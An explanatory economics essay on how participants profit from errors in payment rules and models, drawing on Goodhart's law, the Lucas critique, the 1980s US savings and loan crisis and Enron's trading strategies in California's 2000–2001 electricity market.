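# How agents profit from the gap between an economic model's assumptions and reality

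## How a model's simplifications become a source of profit

An economic model is a simplified description of how people, firms or markets behave, usually a set of equations that predict an outcome from a few measured quantities. Economists use models to forecast inflation, estimate what a tax will raise or work out what something ought to cost. Institutions also use many models to decide what to pay or permit. A government health programme may use one to decide how much to pay an insurer for each patient, and a bank regulator may use one to decide how much capital a bank must hold. People who stand to gain from these decisions can look for places where the model is wrong. Documented and alleged cases range from American savings banks in the 1980s to stock-index options in India in the 2020s.

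The term "payment rule" covers any rule that uses a model's output to determine payments or permissions, such as a fee formula, an auction, a credit rating or a capital requirement. Each relies on a simplification that somebody once judged good enough.

Models simplify because a complete description would be useless. In *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, the economist Milton Friedman (1953) divided a theory into two parts. One is an abstract world that contains only the forces the theory treats as important. The other is a set of rules about when that world can stand in for the real one. Everything in the abstract world is exact. For example, a competitive producer is a price-taker, meaning it is too small to move the price, and the demand curve for its product is perfectly horizontal. The rules for applying the model can't be as exact. Someone has to judge whether a particular producer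 is small enough, and Friedman thought that only experience teaches that judgement.

A researcher's bad judgment produces a bad forecast, but bad judgment in writing a payment rule means that somebody receives too much or too little. The recipients often know their own business better than the person who wrote the rule.

### The model gap

Let x stand for an action that a participant can take, such as enrolling a certain patient, submitting a certain bid or buying a certain bond. The rule pays p(x) for it. The action is really worth v(x) to the party paying. The model gap is the difference:

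g(x) = p(x) − v(x)

The payer hands over p(x), receives something worth v(x), and ends up poorer by g(x). A participant whose own cost is c(x) will choose the action that maximises p(x) − c(x), which is the same thing as

[v(x) − c(x)] + g(x).

The term in brackets is the surplus that the action actually creates. If the gap were the same for every action, a self-interested participant would choose the action that creates the most surplus. When the gap varies, the participant can profit more from a different action, even a wasteful one if its gap is large enough.

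Modellers normally check a rule against past data. If participants took each action x with frequency f(x), the average gap was the sum of f(x)g(x) over all actions, and a careful modeller will have set the payments so that this sum is close to zero. The gaps for individual actions can still be large, because positive and negative terms cancel in the sum.

Suppose a retailer pays a courier a flat £10 per delivery. A nearby delivery is worth £6 to the retailer and costs the courier £3, while a distant one is worth £14 and costs the courier £9. Orders have always split evenly between the two, so as long as the retailer assigns them, the £4 it overpays on each nearby delivery is offset by the £4 it underpays on each distant one. If the courier can choose, however, it will take only nearby deliveries, because it earns £7 on each of those and only £1 on a distant one, even though distant deliveries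 create more surplus (£5 against £3). The retailer then overpays by £4 on every delivery, or 40% of the fee, even though the fee still matches the average value of a delivery in last year's records.

A deviation is an action other than the one the model assumes a participant will take, such as picking only nearby orders. Exploitation, which may be legal or illegal, means choosing an action because of its model gap. A gap is an honest error if nobody chose or enlarged it for gain, as with the retailer's £4 figure before the courier began using it to choose orders.

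### Selecting the largest error

The courier's gap has an obvious pattern. In a rule with many inputs, the errors may look small and random, but agents may still be able to exploit them.

Suppose a rule sets prices for 1,000 possible actions, all equally valuable to the payer and equally costly to the participant. Each price contains an independent error from a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 5%. About two thirds of the prices are within 5% of the correct price, and the errors average out to roughly zero. But a participant who can see the prices takes the best-paid action, so the payer's expected loss is the expected value of the largest of the 1,000 errors.

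Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives an exact expression for this quantity. For the largest of n draws it reduces to

n ∫ x Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ φ(x) dx,

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ(x) is the probability that a draw falls below x. In words: one of the n draws lands at x and the other n − 1 all land below it. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, offer a shortcut that needs no integration, (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴ standard deviations. For 1,000 actions it comes to 3.24 standard deviations, or about 16%.

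| Number of actions | Expected largest error, in standard deviations | The same, if one standard deviation is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.7% |
| 100 | 2.50 | 12.5% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 16.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.87 | 24.3% |

The figure grows slowly with the number of actions, and the first hundred account for much of the damage. Reducing the number of available actions from 1,000 to 10 protects the payer about as well as halving the size of the errors.

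The 16% depends on assumptions that real rules may not meet. It assumes that the participant sees every price and can take any action, and that all actions have the same true value. If true values also vary, independently of the errors and with their own standard deviation of 5%, the best-paid action is well paid partly because it is good, and its expected error drops to about 11.5%. With a standard deviation of 10% in true values, it drops to about 7%. The errors are also assumed to be independent of each other. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.75, most of each error is common to all the actions, so participants can't exploit that part by choosing between them, and the 16% falls to 8%. On the other hand, the normal distribution makes very large errors extremely rare, and a rule with a few gross blunders would offer a larger gain. The example is therefore no guide to the size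 of any actual gap, but it does show that a rule can be accurate on average and still overpay substantially for the action a participant picks.

James Smith and Robert Winkler described the same arithmetic in 2006 and called it the optimizer's curse. *Optimizer's curse*, an online essay on their work, quotes their example of a decision-maker who estimates three alternatives, all truly worth zero, with unbiased errors and picks the one that looks best. The estimate for the chosen alternative is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average. In this example the decision-maker is disappointed by their own choice, whereas under a payment rule the payer makes the errors and someone else does the choosing and keeps the difference.

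A participant who takes the best-paid action without knowing why it pays so well collects, on average, the same 16% as one who has searched the formula for mistakes. A large gap at the chosen action is therefore weak evidence of deliberate exploitation.

### The Lucas critique and Goodhart's law

By the mid-1970s, economists had two accounts of how models fail once governments act on them. Both overlap with exploitation, and writers often conflate the three.

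Robert Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) criticised the use of large statistical forecasting models to compare policies. Such a model computes the next period's economy from the present state, the policy, random shocks and parameters estimated from past data. Lucas objected that the parameters summarise people's decisions, which depend on the policies they expect. When the policy changes, the parameters change too, so simulations that use the old ones are worthless as a guide to the new policy.

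Lucas's clearest numbers concern the investment tax credit, which cuts taxes for firms that buy equipment. The standard estimates treated each credit as permanent. But a government that uses the credit to fight recessions intends it to be temporary, which gives firms a reason to buy equipment sooner. Lucas assumed a cost of capital of 14% a year and depreciation of 15%. If the credit is typically off for five years and then on for one, switching it on raises the amount of capital that firms want by about 4.5 times as much as the standard method implied. For a credit that comes often and never lasts, the ratio is about 7. He expected more realistic delays in investment to reduce the 4.5 somewhat.

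The firms in this example respond to the credit in the direction its designers wanted, but more strongly than forecast, and they aren't looking for a mistake to exploit. Lucas's critique also depends on a change of policy, whereas a fee formula can stay the same for ten years before one participant works out which action it overprices. His remedy doesn't suit payment rules well either. He concluded that governments wanting predictable responses should follow settled rules that the public understands. Publishing a payment rule probably does make responses more predictable, but it also lets every participant calculate p(x) for every x before choosing.

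Goodhart's law is about measures. In 1970 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, helped to estimate an apparently stable relationship between the amount of money people in Britain held, their incomes and interest rates. The Bank used the finding as one argument for lifting direct controls on bank lending in 1971. Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?* that the relationship for broad money, the Bank's main measure, broke down within a couple of years, while the one for narrow money held up. Critics blamed lax policy. Goodhart attributes much of the breakdown to banks that were newly free to compete for deposits. They raised deposit rates so far that some well-placed borrowers could arguably profit by taking a bank loan and redepositing the money straight away, which he calls "round-tripping". Across the developed countries in those years, the relationship that failed worst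 was almost always the one for the central bank's preferred measure.

Goodhart put this observation half-jokingly, saying that a pattern that has held in past data "will tend to collapse" when somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The wording is from Goodhart (1984), a reprint in *Problems of Monetary Management* of his paper for a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in July 1975.

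Goodhart's law describes an outcome but doesn't specify its cause. Round-tripping was exploitation in the strict sense, since borrowers wanted the loan only for the mispriced deposit. Ordinary competition between banks was not exploitation in that sense, but it also helped ruin the measure. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account reposted on a central-banking blog, Goodhart adds the authorities as a cause, which Lucas does not. Officials want to show that they have met the targets they set, and may not intervene when they see the people they regulate manipulating the figure.

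A model gap is narrower than either idea. It is the amount of money that one party gains and another loses from a particular action.

### Friedman's defence of unrealistic assumptions

Many payment rules work tolerably well, even though every model has false assumptions and nearly every rule must therefore have gaps.

Friedman's essay gives the classic explanation of why models simplify. An important theory explains a lot with a little, so it must leave out almost everything, and its assumptions will be false as descriptions. Friedman judged a theory by whether its predictions are accurate enough for the purpose, given how well the alternatives predict and how much effort they take to use. For example, the leaves on a tree are arranged roughly as if each had sought the most sunlight, though leaves don't seek anything. An expert billiard player shoots as if he had solved the equations for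 the balls' paths. Firms behave as if they maximised their returns, because those that behave very differently tend to lose resources and disappear.

In *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions*, Mäki finds ambiguities and inconsistencies in Friedman's essay that let readers draw several different positions from it, so an admirer of Friedman needn't hold the strongest one. But the strongest position is a problem for critics of payment rules. Suppose a formula ignores a hundred facts about each patient and still predicts the cost of care to within 2%. Under that position, listing the hundred facts doesn't count as criticism unless the critic also offers a rival formula that predicts better at an acceptable cost.

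The model's record of accurate predictions comes from actions people took before they could profit from its errors, so it is weak evidence of how well the model will predict once they can. In Friedman's example from physics, the formula for a body falling in a vacuum predicts very well how long a compact ball takes to drop from a roof, but it is wildly wrong for a feather. If somebody offered a dollar for every second an object took to fall beyond the formula's prediction, people would bring feathers, and the formula's long record of accuracy for balls would not protect that person from losing money.

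Friedman came close to conceding this. He wrote that the important problem is to "specify the circumstances under which the formula works", and he warned that a theory's success for one purpose doesn't establish its success for another. A theory might correctly predict which industries will adopt basing-point pricing, a system of setting delivered prices that can help sellers collude, and still fail to predict whether prosecutors will find enough evidence of a conspiracy. Lucas similarly argued that a statistical model's good short-term forecasts are no evidence that its policy simulations are reliable. Attaching money to a model's output also changes the model's purpose, so its earlier success doesn't establish that it will work in the new role.

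The remaining disagreement is fairly small. A follower of Friedman can accept the reply and still insist on judging a payment rule by its predictions, as long as those predictions are about behaviour under the rule itself. The old record is good enough when participants can't influence x, or when changing x would cost them more than they could gain from the gap. In those cases, the false assumptions are as harmless as Friedman thought.

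If firms that happen to do what pays will prosper and expand, as his remark about survival suggests, then under a payment rule, firms that happen to profit from large gaps between the model and reality will expand too, even if no one inside them has noticed the gaps.

### Why exploitation often fails to close the gap

Arbitrage means buying something where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive, which pushes the two prices together. If exploiting a model's simplifications works the same way, the gaps between the model and reality should be short-lived, and the people who profit from them benefit everyone and are rewarded for finding the model's errors.

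A lender who keeps losing money on one type of loan stops making it. *Looting* (Akerlof and Romer 1993), a study of owners who bankrupt their own firms for gain, summarizes the research on private lending roughly as follows: people will not lend repeatedly on terms that let borrowers exploit them, so if the lending continues, something such as collateral, contract terms or reputation must be protecting the lender. On this view, a gap that seems to last for years may not be real. The critic's estimate of v(x) may leave out something the payer is getting for the money.

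Arbitrage corrects a price because the arbitrageur's own orders move it. Each purchase of the underpriced item raises its price, so the profit shrinks as people take it. A fixed formula has no such feedback. The thousandth claim for an overpriced action earns the same p(x) as the first and is overpaid by the same amount, so the total loss grows until somebody rewrites the rule or refuses to keep paying under it. For that to happen, the losing party must notice the loss and be able to withdraw.

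Some parties that lose money can't withdraw. Akerlof and Romer make an exception for governments, which can use taxes to keep accepting losing terms long after a private lender would have run out of money. The taxpayers who cover the loss can't opt out individually.

Some people may never notice that their model of a situation is wrong. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2016) analyses people who learn sensibly from experience but consider only wrong models. In one example, a consumer believes that a price schedule is a straight line when it actually bends, and so responds to the average price instead of the price of the next unit, which is what matters. More data will not correct this mistake, because the consumer never considers the true schedule. If behaviour settles down at all, it settles around whichever wrong belief fits best. The data also come from the consumer's own purchases,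 so they may not reveal what different purchases would have cost. This is a theoretical result, and it leaves open how many real buyers are in that position.

Even when the losing party notices and acts, its response may work only for a while. At the end of 1973 the Bank of England limited the growth of interest-bearing deposits, a scheme known as the corset, which gave banks a reason to stop bidding up deposit rates. Broad money growth slowed rapidly. When the authorities brought the corset back during the sterling crisis of 1976, Goodhart recalls, the banks were better prepared to route business around it. As its removal approached in the summer of 1980, he and his colleagues forecast that business returning to the banks would help push broad money up by somewhat over 2% in June, but it rose by nearly 5%.

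The arbitrage objection is therefore strongest for a private payer that spends its own money, reads its own accounts and can take its business elsewhere. It is much weaker for a public programme or a buyer who doesn't know what to look for.

### What to ask of each case

These arguments leave four things to find out about any particular episode.

- Which assumption failed? A payment rule can lose money for many reasons, including bad luck. If the failed assumption has a name (the model treated a large trader as a price-taker, say), it is possible to check whether the profitable actions really were the ones for which that assumption is false.
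- Who controlled the input? Participants can exploit only what they can influence. The courier chose among orders. Other participants report the figures that go into the formula, or trade in the market whose price it uses.
- Who lost, and how much? The payment p(x) is usually on record somewhere. The true value v(x) almost never is, and estimates of a loss can differ widely for that reason alone. The identity of the loser also gives some idea of how long the gap could have lasted.
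- What shows intent? Profit by itself doesn't, since choosing the best-paid action produces large gaps without any knowledge of the error. Conduct that makes no sense at true values is better evidence, for example when a trader accepts a loss in one place to enlarge a payment in another. So is behaviour that changes abruptly when the rule changes, although innocent participants respond to new rules too. The most direct evidence is a document in which the participants describe the gap and their plan for it, and outsiders seldom see one unless a court or an official inquiry forces it into the open.

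## Savings banks in the 1980s: owners who gained from bankruptcy

In the American savings and loan industry of the 1980s, some owners could make more money by ruining the business than by keeping it sound. Bank regulators have long assumed that owners want their bank to be worth as much as possible. If that is true, owners with their own money at stake will lend carefully, and the regulator mainly has to make sure they have enough at stake.

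A savings and loan association, or thrift, takes in savings and lends them to home buyers. According to Robinson's *Savings and Loan Crisis*, almost 4,000 thrifts held about half of the country's home mortgages in 1980. A federal insurance fund promised to repay depositors if a thrift failed, so depositors had little reason to watch what it did with their money, and regulators had to watch for them. Regulators required each thrift to keep a minimum amount of capital, meaning assets minus debts, and owners could pay themselves dividends only if the thrift still met that minimum afterwards. This requirement is a payment rule because an accounting figure determines whether owners can take money out.

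### How the rules loosened

Interest rates rose steeply in the late 1970s. Thrifts had to pay savers more, while their old fixed-rate mortgages earned the same as before. By 1980, according to Akerlof and Romer, the industry as a whole was more than $100 billion short. Closing the insolvent thrifts in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion, and the insurance fund had $6.3 billion. Officials relaxed the rules instead and hoped that thrifts would recover once interest rates fell. The main changes appear in the FDIC's *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, a history by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures ordinary banks:

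- The thrifts' regulator, the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, cut required capital from 5% of insured deposits to 3% and let new thrifts take 20 years to reach it. With $2 million of capital, a new thrift could hold $1.3 billion of assets by the end of its first year.
- Congress removed the ceilings on deposit interest rates and raised the insurance limit from $40,000 to $100,000 per account. Any thrift could now attract insured money by paying a little more for it.
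- Federally chartered thrifts with shareholders had needed at least 400 of them, none holding more than 10%. From April 1982 one person could own the whole thrift.
- Thrifts could lend developers the full appraised value of a building project.

A change in the treatment of "goodwill" shows how much depended on the assumption about owners. When a buyer pays more for a firm than its recorded net worth, accountants record the difference as an asset, because they assume that nobody overpays and so the firm must have some hidden value. Akerlof and Romer describe a thrift that owes its depositors $3.8 billion and holds mortgages on which borrowers owe $4 billion, but which would sell for only $3 billion. Another thrift takes it over for nothing. The buyer has taken on $800 million of net debt, but its books show $800 million of goodwill and no loss.

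The mortgages were marked down by $1 billion, and as borrowers repay that amount, the buyer can report $143 million of income a year for seven years. It writes off the goodwill over 40 years, at only $20 million a year. The takeover really costs the buyer $80 million a year, but its reported profit rises by $43 million, which the owners may pay to themselves. An owner who wanted a valuable thrift would have refused the deal. Thrifts booked $15 billion of goodwill in 1982 alone.

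### Akerlof and Romer's model

The model has three dates (0, 1 and 2) and no uncertainty. At date 0 the owner puts in some money, takes in deposits L and buys a set of assets A. The assets pay R₁(A) at date 1 and R₂(A) at date 2, and the interest rates in the two intervals are r₁ and r₂. In date-1 money, the thrift is truly worth

V(A) = R₁(A) + R₂(A)/(1 + r₂) − (1 + r₁)L.

V* is the highest value of V(A) that any permitted choice of assets can achieve.

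At date 1 the owner takes a dividend D, and the thrift can raise new deposits to pay it. Regulators cap the dividend at M(A), which depends on how accountants value the assets, and M* is the highest cap that any permitted choice of assets can achieve. At date 2 the thrift closes. The owner receives whatever is left, V(A) − D in date-1 money, but limited liability means that this can't fall below zero. The owner's total is therefore

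D + max{0, V(A) − D} = max{D, V(A)}.

Since D can't exceed M(A), the owner can get at most the larger of M* and V*. If M* is at most V*, the owner picks the assets that make the thrift most valuable, and the government's guarantee costs nothing. If M* is greater than V*, the owner picks the assets that permit the largest dividend, takes that dividend and leaves the debts to the insurer.

Suppose that sound lending would make a thrift worth $10 million (V* = 10), but the accounting rules allow a dividend of $15 million (M* = 15). The owner takes the $15 million. If a developer then proposes a project that will lose the thrift $40 million, but whose inflated early income would raise the permitted dividend to $16 million, the owner accepts it to gain another $1 million.

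| Owner's choice ($ millions) | True value before dividend | Owner receives | Insurer loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lend soundly and keep the thrift solvent | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Lend soundly and take the largest dividend | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| Accept the project and take the largest dividend | −30 | 16 | 46 |

The insurer's loss is the model gap, which is the amount the rule let the owner take minus what the thrift was worth. In the last row, the insurer loses $46 million and the owner ends up $6 million better off than an honest owner would. The other $40 million is destroyed. Akerlof and Romer call the strategy looting because rioters also destroy far more than they carry away.

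In practice, many owners broke the law to take money out of their banks, so an extended version of the model deducts the expected cost of prosecution from M*. In this version, weak enforcement has the same effect as lax accounting.

Construction loans were well suited to raising M. The FDIC history describes, for example, a developer who wants $1 million for two years at 12% interest with a 4% fee. The thrift lends $1.28 million, uses the extra $280,000 to pay itself the interest and fee, and reports that money as income. The borrower can't miss an interest payment while that reserve lasts, even if the building is worthless. Borrowers often gave no personal guarantee. A thrift with capital equal to 3% of its assets needed to report a return only three percentage points above its cost of funds to show a one-year profit equal to its owner's entire investment.

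### Looting or gambling?

Most economists explained the losses differently, as "gambling for resurrection". Suppose a thrift worth −$5 million can make an even bet to gain $20 million or lose $30 million. The bet loses $5 million on average, but the owner's stake is already worthless, so he loses nothing more if the bet fails and has a 50% chance of owning a thrift worth $15 million. Robinson describes the "zombies" of the 1980s, insolvent thrifts that regulators left open, in roughly these terms.

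An owner who gambles on risky loans still wants them repaid, but Akerlof and Romer argue that many failed thrifts behaved as if their owners didn't care. They kept poor records, didn't verify what borrowers told them and sometimes didn't ask for a loan application at all. These precautions cost little, and a gambler would want them. FCA, a thrift based in Oakland that grew to $34 billion in assets, reportedly lent to any developer who would pay 20% interest plus fees. At Empire Savings, near Dallas, the owners and friendly developers sold land back and forth at rising prices so that an appraiser could cite the sales as evidence of value. Empire also paid finder's fees for recruiting new people to act as developers.

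Missing paperwork does not by itself show that owners meant to profit from bankruptcy, because incompetence could also explain it. According to the FDIC history, few thrifts had managers who understood construction lending. But incompetence can't explain the land sales at Empire, which took effort and made no sense given what the land was really worth.

The economists Gregory Mankiw and Robert Hall commented on Akerlof and Romer's paper when it appeared. Mankiw wasn't persuaded that looting was the main motive. He pointed out that a sensible gambler also loots, in case the gamble fails. If looting had been the main aim, the owners of failed thrifts ought to have ended up rich, and he saw no proof that they had. He also suspected that hindsight influenced how the owners were judged. The oil price halved in 1986, and if it had doubled instead, people might have admired the owners of Texan thrifts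 for their foresight. That is a fair point about the buildings, but a lender counting on an oil boom still needed documents to collect the money. Mankiw replied that gambling for resurrection doesn't attract the best businessmen.

Hall complained that the paper covers in detail how thrifts inflated their income but surprisingly little of how owners got the money out. The account of Empire, for instance, leaves out whether its owners gained anything. Managers caught up in a lending frenzy might have done the same things for little personal profit.

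Some of the paper's evidence comes from a 1988 swap in which the Southmark Corporation gave a group of companies to San Jacinto Savings of Houston, a thrift it wholly owned, in exchange for real estate. Regulators approved the swap because an investment bank had valued the companies at $140.6 million. By 1990 the companies were clearly worth less than nothing. If that was already true in 1988, Southmark had removed roughly $140 million of property from an insured thrift without declaring a dividend. The later collapse in value doesn't prove that anyone at Southmark knew in 1988 that the companies were worthless.

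Columbia Savings, in California, bought shaky securities that helped finance the takeover of Storer Communications. According to a journalist whom Akerlof and Romer cite, a partnership belonging to the family of the man who controlled Columbia obtained options on Storer shares for $132,000 and sold them for $7 million about a year after the takeover. Columbia's failure cost the government $1.1 billion. One deal can't account for a loss of that size, but the model predicts this kind of disproportion between an owner's gain and the government's loss.

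### Land prices in Dallas

Looting can also mislead people who have no part in it. Akerlof and Romer model a land market in which some developers know the true demand for buildings and the rest, the "copycats", infer it from the price of land. When developers with looted money start buying without caring about profit, the price rises. The copycats take this as a sign of strong demand and buy more. If copycats make up a share β of the market, the price rises 1/(1 − β) times as much as it would if every developer were informed, or ten times as much when only 10% are informed.

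In 1983 a fifth of office space was vacant in both Houston and Dallas–Fort Worth. Construction in Houston fell from 29 million square feet that year to 3.5 million in 1985. But in Dallas–Fort Worth it rose to an estimated 20 million square feet in 1985 and was still 14 million in 1986, when 32% of offices were vacant. Thrifts financed much of the construction. The assets of Texas thrifts grew by 99% between 1982 and 1986, compared with 27% for the state's commercial banks.

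Hall objected that the model fails if developers read the trade press. Akerlof and Romer's own evidence supports him. In October 1983 a leading Dallas developer told the *National Real Estate Investor News* that thrifts were causing the overbuilding. Easy loans could explain a good deal of the construction without any copycats. The Dallas figures show that thrifts financed buildings the city didn't need, but they don't measure the multiplier.

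### How much of the loss was looting?

By the end of 2004, the crisis had cost taxpayers $124 billion directly, and healthy thrifts and banks had paid about $30 billion more, according to Ely's *Savings and Loan Crisis*.

Akerlof and Romer found that the thrifts on government lists of suspected fraud cost $54 billion to resolve. That total includes ordinary losses at those thrifts, some of them probably left over from the 1970s, but omits several notorious cases. They also compared thrifts that had shareholders with mutual thrifts, which legally belonged to their depositors and whose managers had much less to gain. Between 1983 and 1988, 26.8% of the shareholder-owned thrifts failed, against 8.1% of the mutuals. If all thrifts had performed like the mutuals after 1982, the clean-up would have cost just under $60 billion in 1993 dollars instead of $140 billion. Hall thought the contrast in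 failure rates pointed more clearly to looting than their other evidence did. But shareholders also profit when a gamble succeeds, so the $80 billion difference includes losses from gambling and bad management as well as looting.

Estimates of fraud alone are much lower. A national commission that reported to the president and Congress in 1993 estimated that fraud probably caused 10% to 15% of net losses, according to *The Failure of Madison Guaranty and the Savings & Loan Crisis*, an appendix to an independent counsel's report. That would be $16 billion to $24 billion of a $160 billion total. The analyst Bert Ely had estimated only $5 billion, or 3% of the expected cost, according to the Roanoke Times' *Fraud Little Factor When Thrifts Fail, Study Finds* (1990).

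Fraud looks much more significant when measured by the number of thrifts involved than by its share of the losses. Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO) found fraud or insider abuse at every one of a group of failed thrifts that included some of the largest, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fraud May Have Big Role in S&L Failures, GAO Says*. William Seidman, who ran the clean-up, said that investigators had found fraud at 60% of failed thrifts and that it was the main element in half of those. GAO's *Thrift Failures* (1993) reports that the government took civil or criminal action against individuals at 271 of 723 failed thrifts. Fraud could still account for a small share of the losses, since a thrift with a crooked owner may have lost most of its money on old mortgages.

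The dollar estimates also depend on what counts as a loss from fraud. In the worked example, an investigator could attribute the whole $46 million to the owner's scheme, or could call $40 million of it a bad property loan. A fraud estimate would leave out legal looting, though Akerlof and Romer thought the opportunities for it were relatively small. If the commission's figure is about right, looting caused a minority of the total loss, but still many billions of dollars.

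### William Black and control fraud

William Black, the commission's deputy director, uses the term "control fraud" for cases in which the person who runs a firm uses it to defraud others. In Cato Unbound's *Surreal Fiddling While Rome Burns* (2008), he argues that economists overlook this kind of fraud because their models assume it away, usually implicitly. In *Finance Refuses to Take Akerlof and Romer Seriously about Looting* (2014), he complains that economists refuse to apply the looting paper to the later financial crisis.

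Black's main example is a dispute over "direct investments", in which a thrift buys a stake in a project instead of lending to it. The Bank Board proposed limiting these to 10% of a thrift's assets. Charles Keating, who controlled Lincoln Savings in California, hired the economists George Benston and Alan Greenspan to oppose the limit. They studied the 32 thrifts that exceeded it, found that these reported higher profits and fewer large losses than other thrifts, and recommended them as an example to the industry. Black writes that all 32 had failed within about two years.

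Black thinks such a result was predictable. Borrowers who don't intend to repay will agree to very high interest and fees, so a thrift that grows fast by lending to them reports record profits until the loans go bad. A statistical study done during the boom that measures success by reported income will therefore rate most highly whatever practice inflates income most. The Bank Board instead treated very fast growth as a warning, even at thrifts with excellent accounts. From 1985 it restricted growth, which Black says caused the remaining frauds to collapse.

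Ely's 3% estimate is the strongest challenge to the importance Black gives to fraud, though it came 18 years before the essay. The FDIC history also concludes that most thrifts were not "fraud-ridden" and that risky development loans were the most likely main cause of failures after 1982. A collapse in property prices could have bankrupted many of the 32 thrifts even if their owners had been honest. Black answers that many of them operated in states with strong economic growth, and that moderately riskier investments wouldn't have bankrupted all 32.

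His criticism of the statistics is valid even if fraud was rare. An honest but foolish lender who books fees in advance on bad loans reports the same early profits as a looter, so Benston and Greenspan's comparison could have misled them even if all 32 owners had been honest.

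## California's electricity market, 2000 to 2001

Companies in California's wholesale electricity market profited by reporting plans that they didn't intend to carry out, much as the thrift owners had with income that their loans hadn't earned.

In 1996 California decided to let a market set the wholesale price of electricity. The average price, including the cost of reserves, was about $33 per megawatt-hour in both 1998 and 1999, according to *Market Manipulation in California's Electricity Markets* by the energy economist Andrew Kleit (2017). In December 2000 it was $264. By then the state's big utilities were running out of money, and parts of California had occasional blackouts until May 2001.

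The market's rules assumed that companies' schedules reflected their real intentions and that congestion inside a pricing zone could be ignored. When the federal regulator later calculated refunds, it assumed that the natural gas market was liquid, meaning no single trader's orders would move the price much.

### Schedules, balancing and zones

Electricity production has to be planned in advance because electricity is hard to store and supply must match demand at every moment. On the day before delivery, buyers and sellers traded in an auction run by the Power Exchange. Every seller received the same price, set by the last bid needed to meet demand. Companies then sent the Independent System Operator (ISO), which ran the grid, schedules listing how much electricity they would put in, how much their customers would take out, and where. The two amounts had to match.

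In practice, the electricity a company supplies never exactly matches what its customers use, so the California Independent System Operator (ISO) ran a second market in real time to make up the difference. A company that supplied more than its customers used received the real-time price for the excess. The designers expected this market to supply less than 5% of the state's electricity, according to *Price Manipulation in Western Markets* (2003), the final report of a Federal Energy Regulatory Commission staff investigation.

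Power lines have limited capacity, which California managed mainly by dividing the state into a northern and a southern zone, each with its own price. When schedules threatened to overload the lines between the zones, the ISO charged companies for using them in the busy direction. It paid companies that scheduled electricity the other way, because this "counterflow" makes room on the line. Within a zone, every plant received the same price, as if its electricity could reach every customer there.

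### Being paid not to generate

The basic congestion game needs only one zone and one full transmission line. Suppose a plant behind the line sells electricity at the zonal price of $50 per megawatt-hour. The line can't carry any more electricity, so the ISO tells the plant not to run. The plant no longer has to buy fuel, so it buys back its obligation for $20 and keeps $30 per megawatt-hour without generating anything. The ISO pays a plant on the other side of the line, at $70 say, to serve the customers.

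The whole $30 is a model gap, because electricity stuck behind a full line is worth nothing to the people paying for it. The payment can look like fair compensation if the first plant's fuel costs $20, since the plant would have made the same profit by running. But a plant whose fuel costs $60 can collect the $30 too. It would lose $10 per megawatt-hour by generating, so it would normally stay shut. If its owner is confident that the line will be full, he can sell at $50 and wait for the ISO to tell him not to run. His sale adds to the scheduled electricity that the ISO has to remove. His main risk is that the line clears and he has to run the plant at a loss.

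Setting separate prices at the two ends of the line would close the gap. The price behind the line would fall until enough plants preferred not to run, to $20 in this example. At that price, the owner of the $60 plant would have no reason to offer anything.

Traders in California played versions of this game on congested lines, including those linking the state's grid to its neighbours. In May 1999 the energy company Enron scheduled 2,900 megawatts over a line to Nevada that had room for 15. The schedule triggered the ISO's congestion procedures, and Enron later paid the Power Exchange a settlement. Kleit describes a similar practice called "cut schedules", in which firms scheduled electricity on a congested line and then accepted payment to cancel it. New rules largely ended that practice in August 2000.

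### Fat Boy, Ricochet and Death Star

The Houston company Enron was a leading energy trader until it went bankrupt in late 2001 and its accounts turned out to be fraudulent. Its traders gave their California strategies colourful names, which became notorious when FERC published the company's internal memos.

In the strategy called Fat Boy, traders exploited the ISO's rule that scheduled supply and demand must match by reporting demand that didn't exist. For example, a trader with 600 megawatts to sell and customers who would use only 500 would report 600 megawatts of demand. On the day, the ISO paid the trader the real-time price for the extra 100 megawatts.

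This was profitable because real-time prices were often higher than day-ahead prices. The gap arose largely because California's three big utilities had begun to understate their demand in the day-ahead auction to lower its price. They had to buy almost all their electricity in these daily markets, while the state limited what they could charge most customers. Because the real-time price was capped, they had no reason to bid above the cap the day before. On 26 August 2000 the largest utility, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), expected to need 9,060 megawatts in the hour after noon. It offered to buy the full amount only at $75 or less, and half of it at $200. The auction price was $249, so PG&E bought 3,813 megawatts and left more than 5,200 for the real-time market.

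Fat Boy supplied real electricity when the ISO was short of it. The energy company Reliant told investigators that the ISO had created an artificial point of demand for it so that its schedules would balance. The profit wasn't certain. On 20 and 21 May 2000, real-time prices reached the $750 cap while day-ahead prices were between $40 and $50. On 22 May, Enron and Powerex, the trading arm of a Canadian utility, overstated their schedules by 1,000 to 2,000 megawatts and profited. They continued the next day, but the real-time price fell to around $200 and the day-ahead price rose to between $300 and $500, so they would have earned more by selling in advance.

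Ricochet depended on the ISO treating electricity from outside California as new supply. A trader bought electricity in the day-ahead auction and exported it to another company, which took a fee. The trader then sold the same electricity back to the ISO in real time. The ISO had lowered its price cap to $250 by August 2000, but the cap didn't cover last-minute emergency purchases, and the ISO would pay almost anything for those to avoid a blackout. According to FERC's staff, ten companies may have made close to $10 million from such trades in the first week of December 2000.

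Avoiding the cap can't fully explain the trades. According to researchers whom Kleit cites, the ISO made few emergency purchases until November, after most of the suspect trades had taken place. The earlier trades probably exploited the ordinary difference between day-ahead and real-time prices. In either case, the ISO paid more for the same electricity because it was labeled differently. As Kleit notes, the detour doesn't seem to have changed which plants ran.

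Enron's Death Star strategy relied on the ISO knowing about schedules on its own lines but not on lines that other organisations controlled. Enron scheduled electricity through California against the direction of congestion, then used outside lines to schedule it back to where it had started. Because the schedules formed a closed loop, no plant had to run and no customer received any electricity. But the ISO's software treated scheduled flows as physical ones, so the ISO paid Enron for relieving congestion. Enron had relieved none, so the entire payment came from the gap between the software's model and the actual grid.

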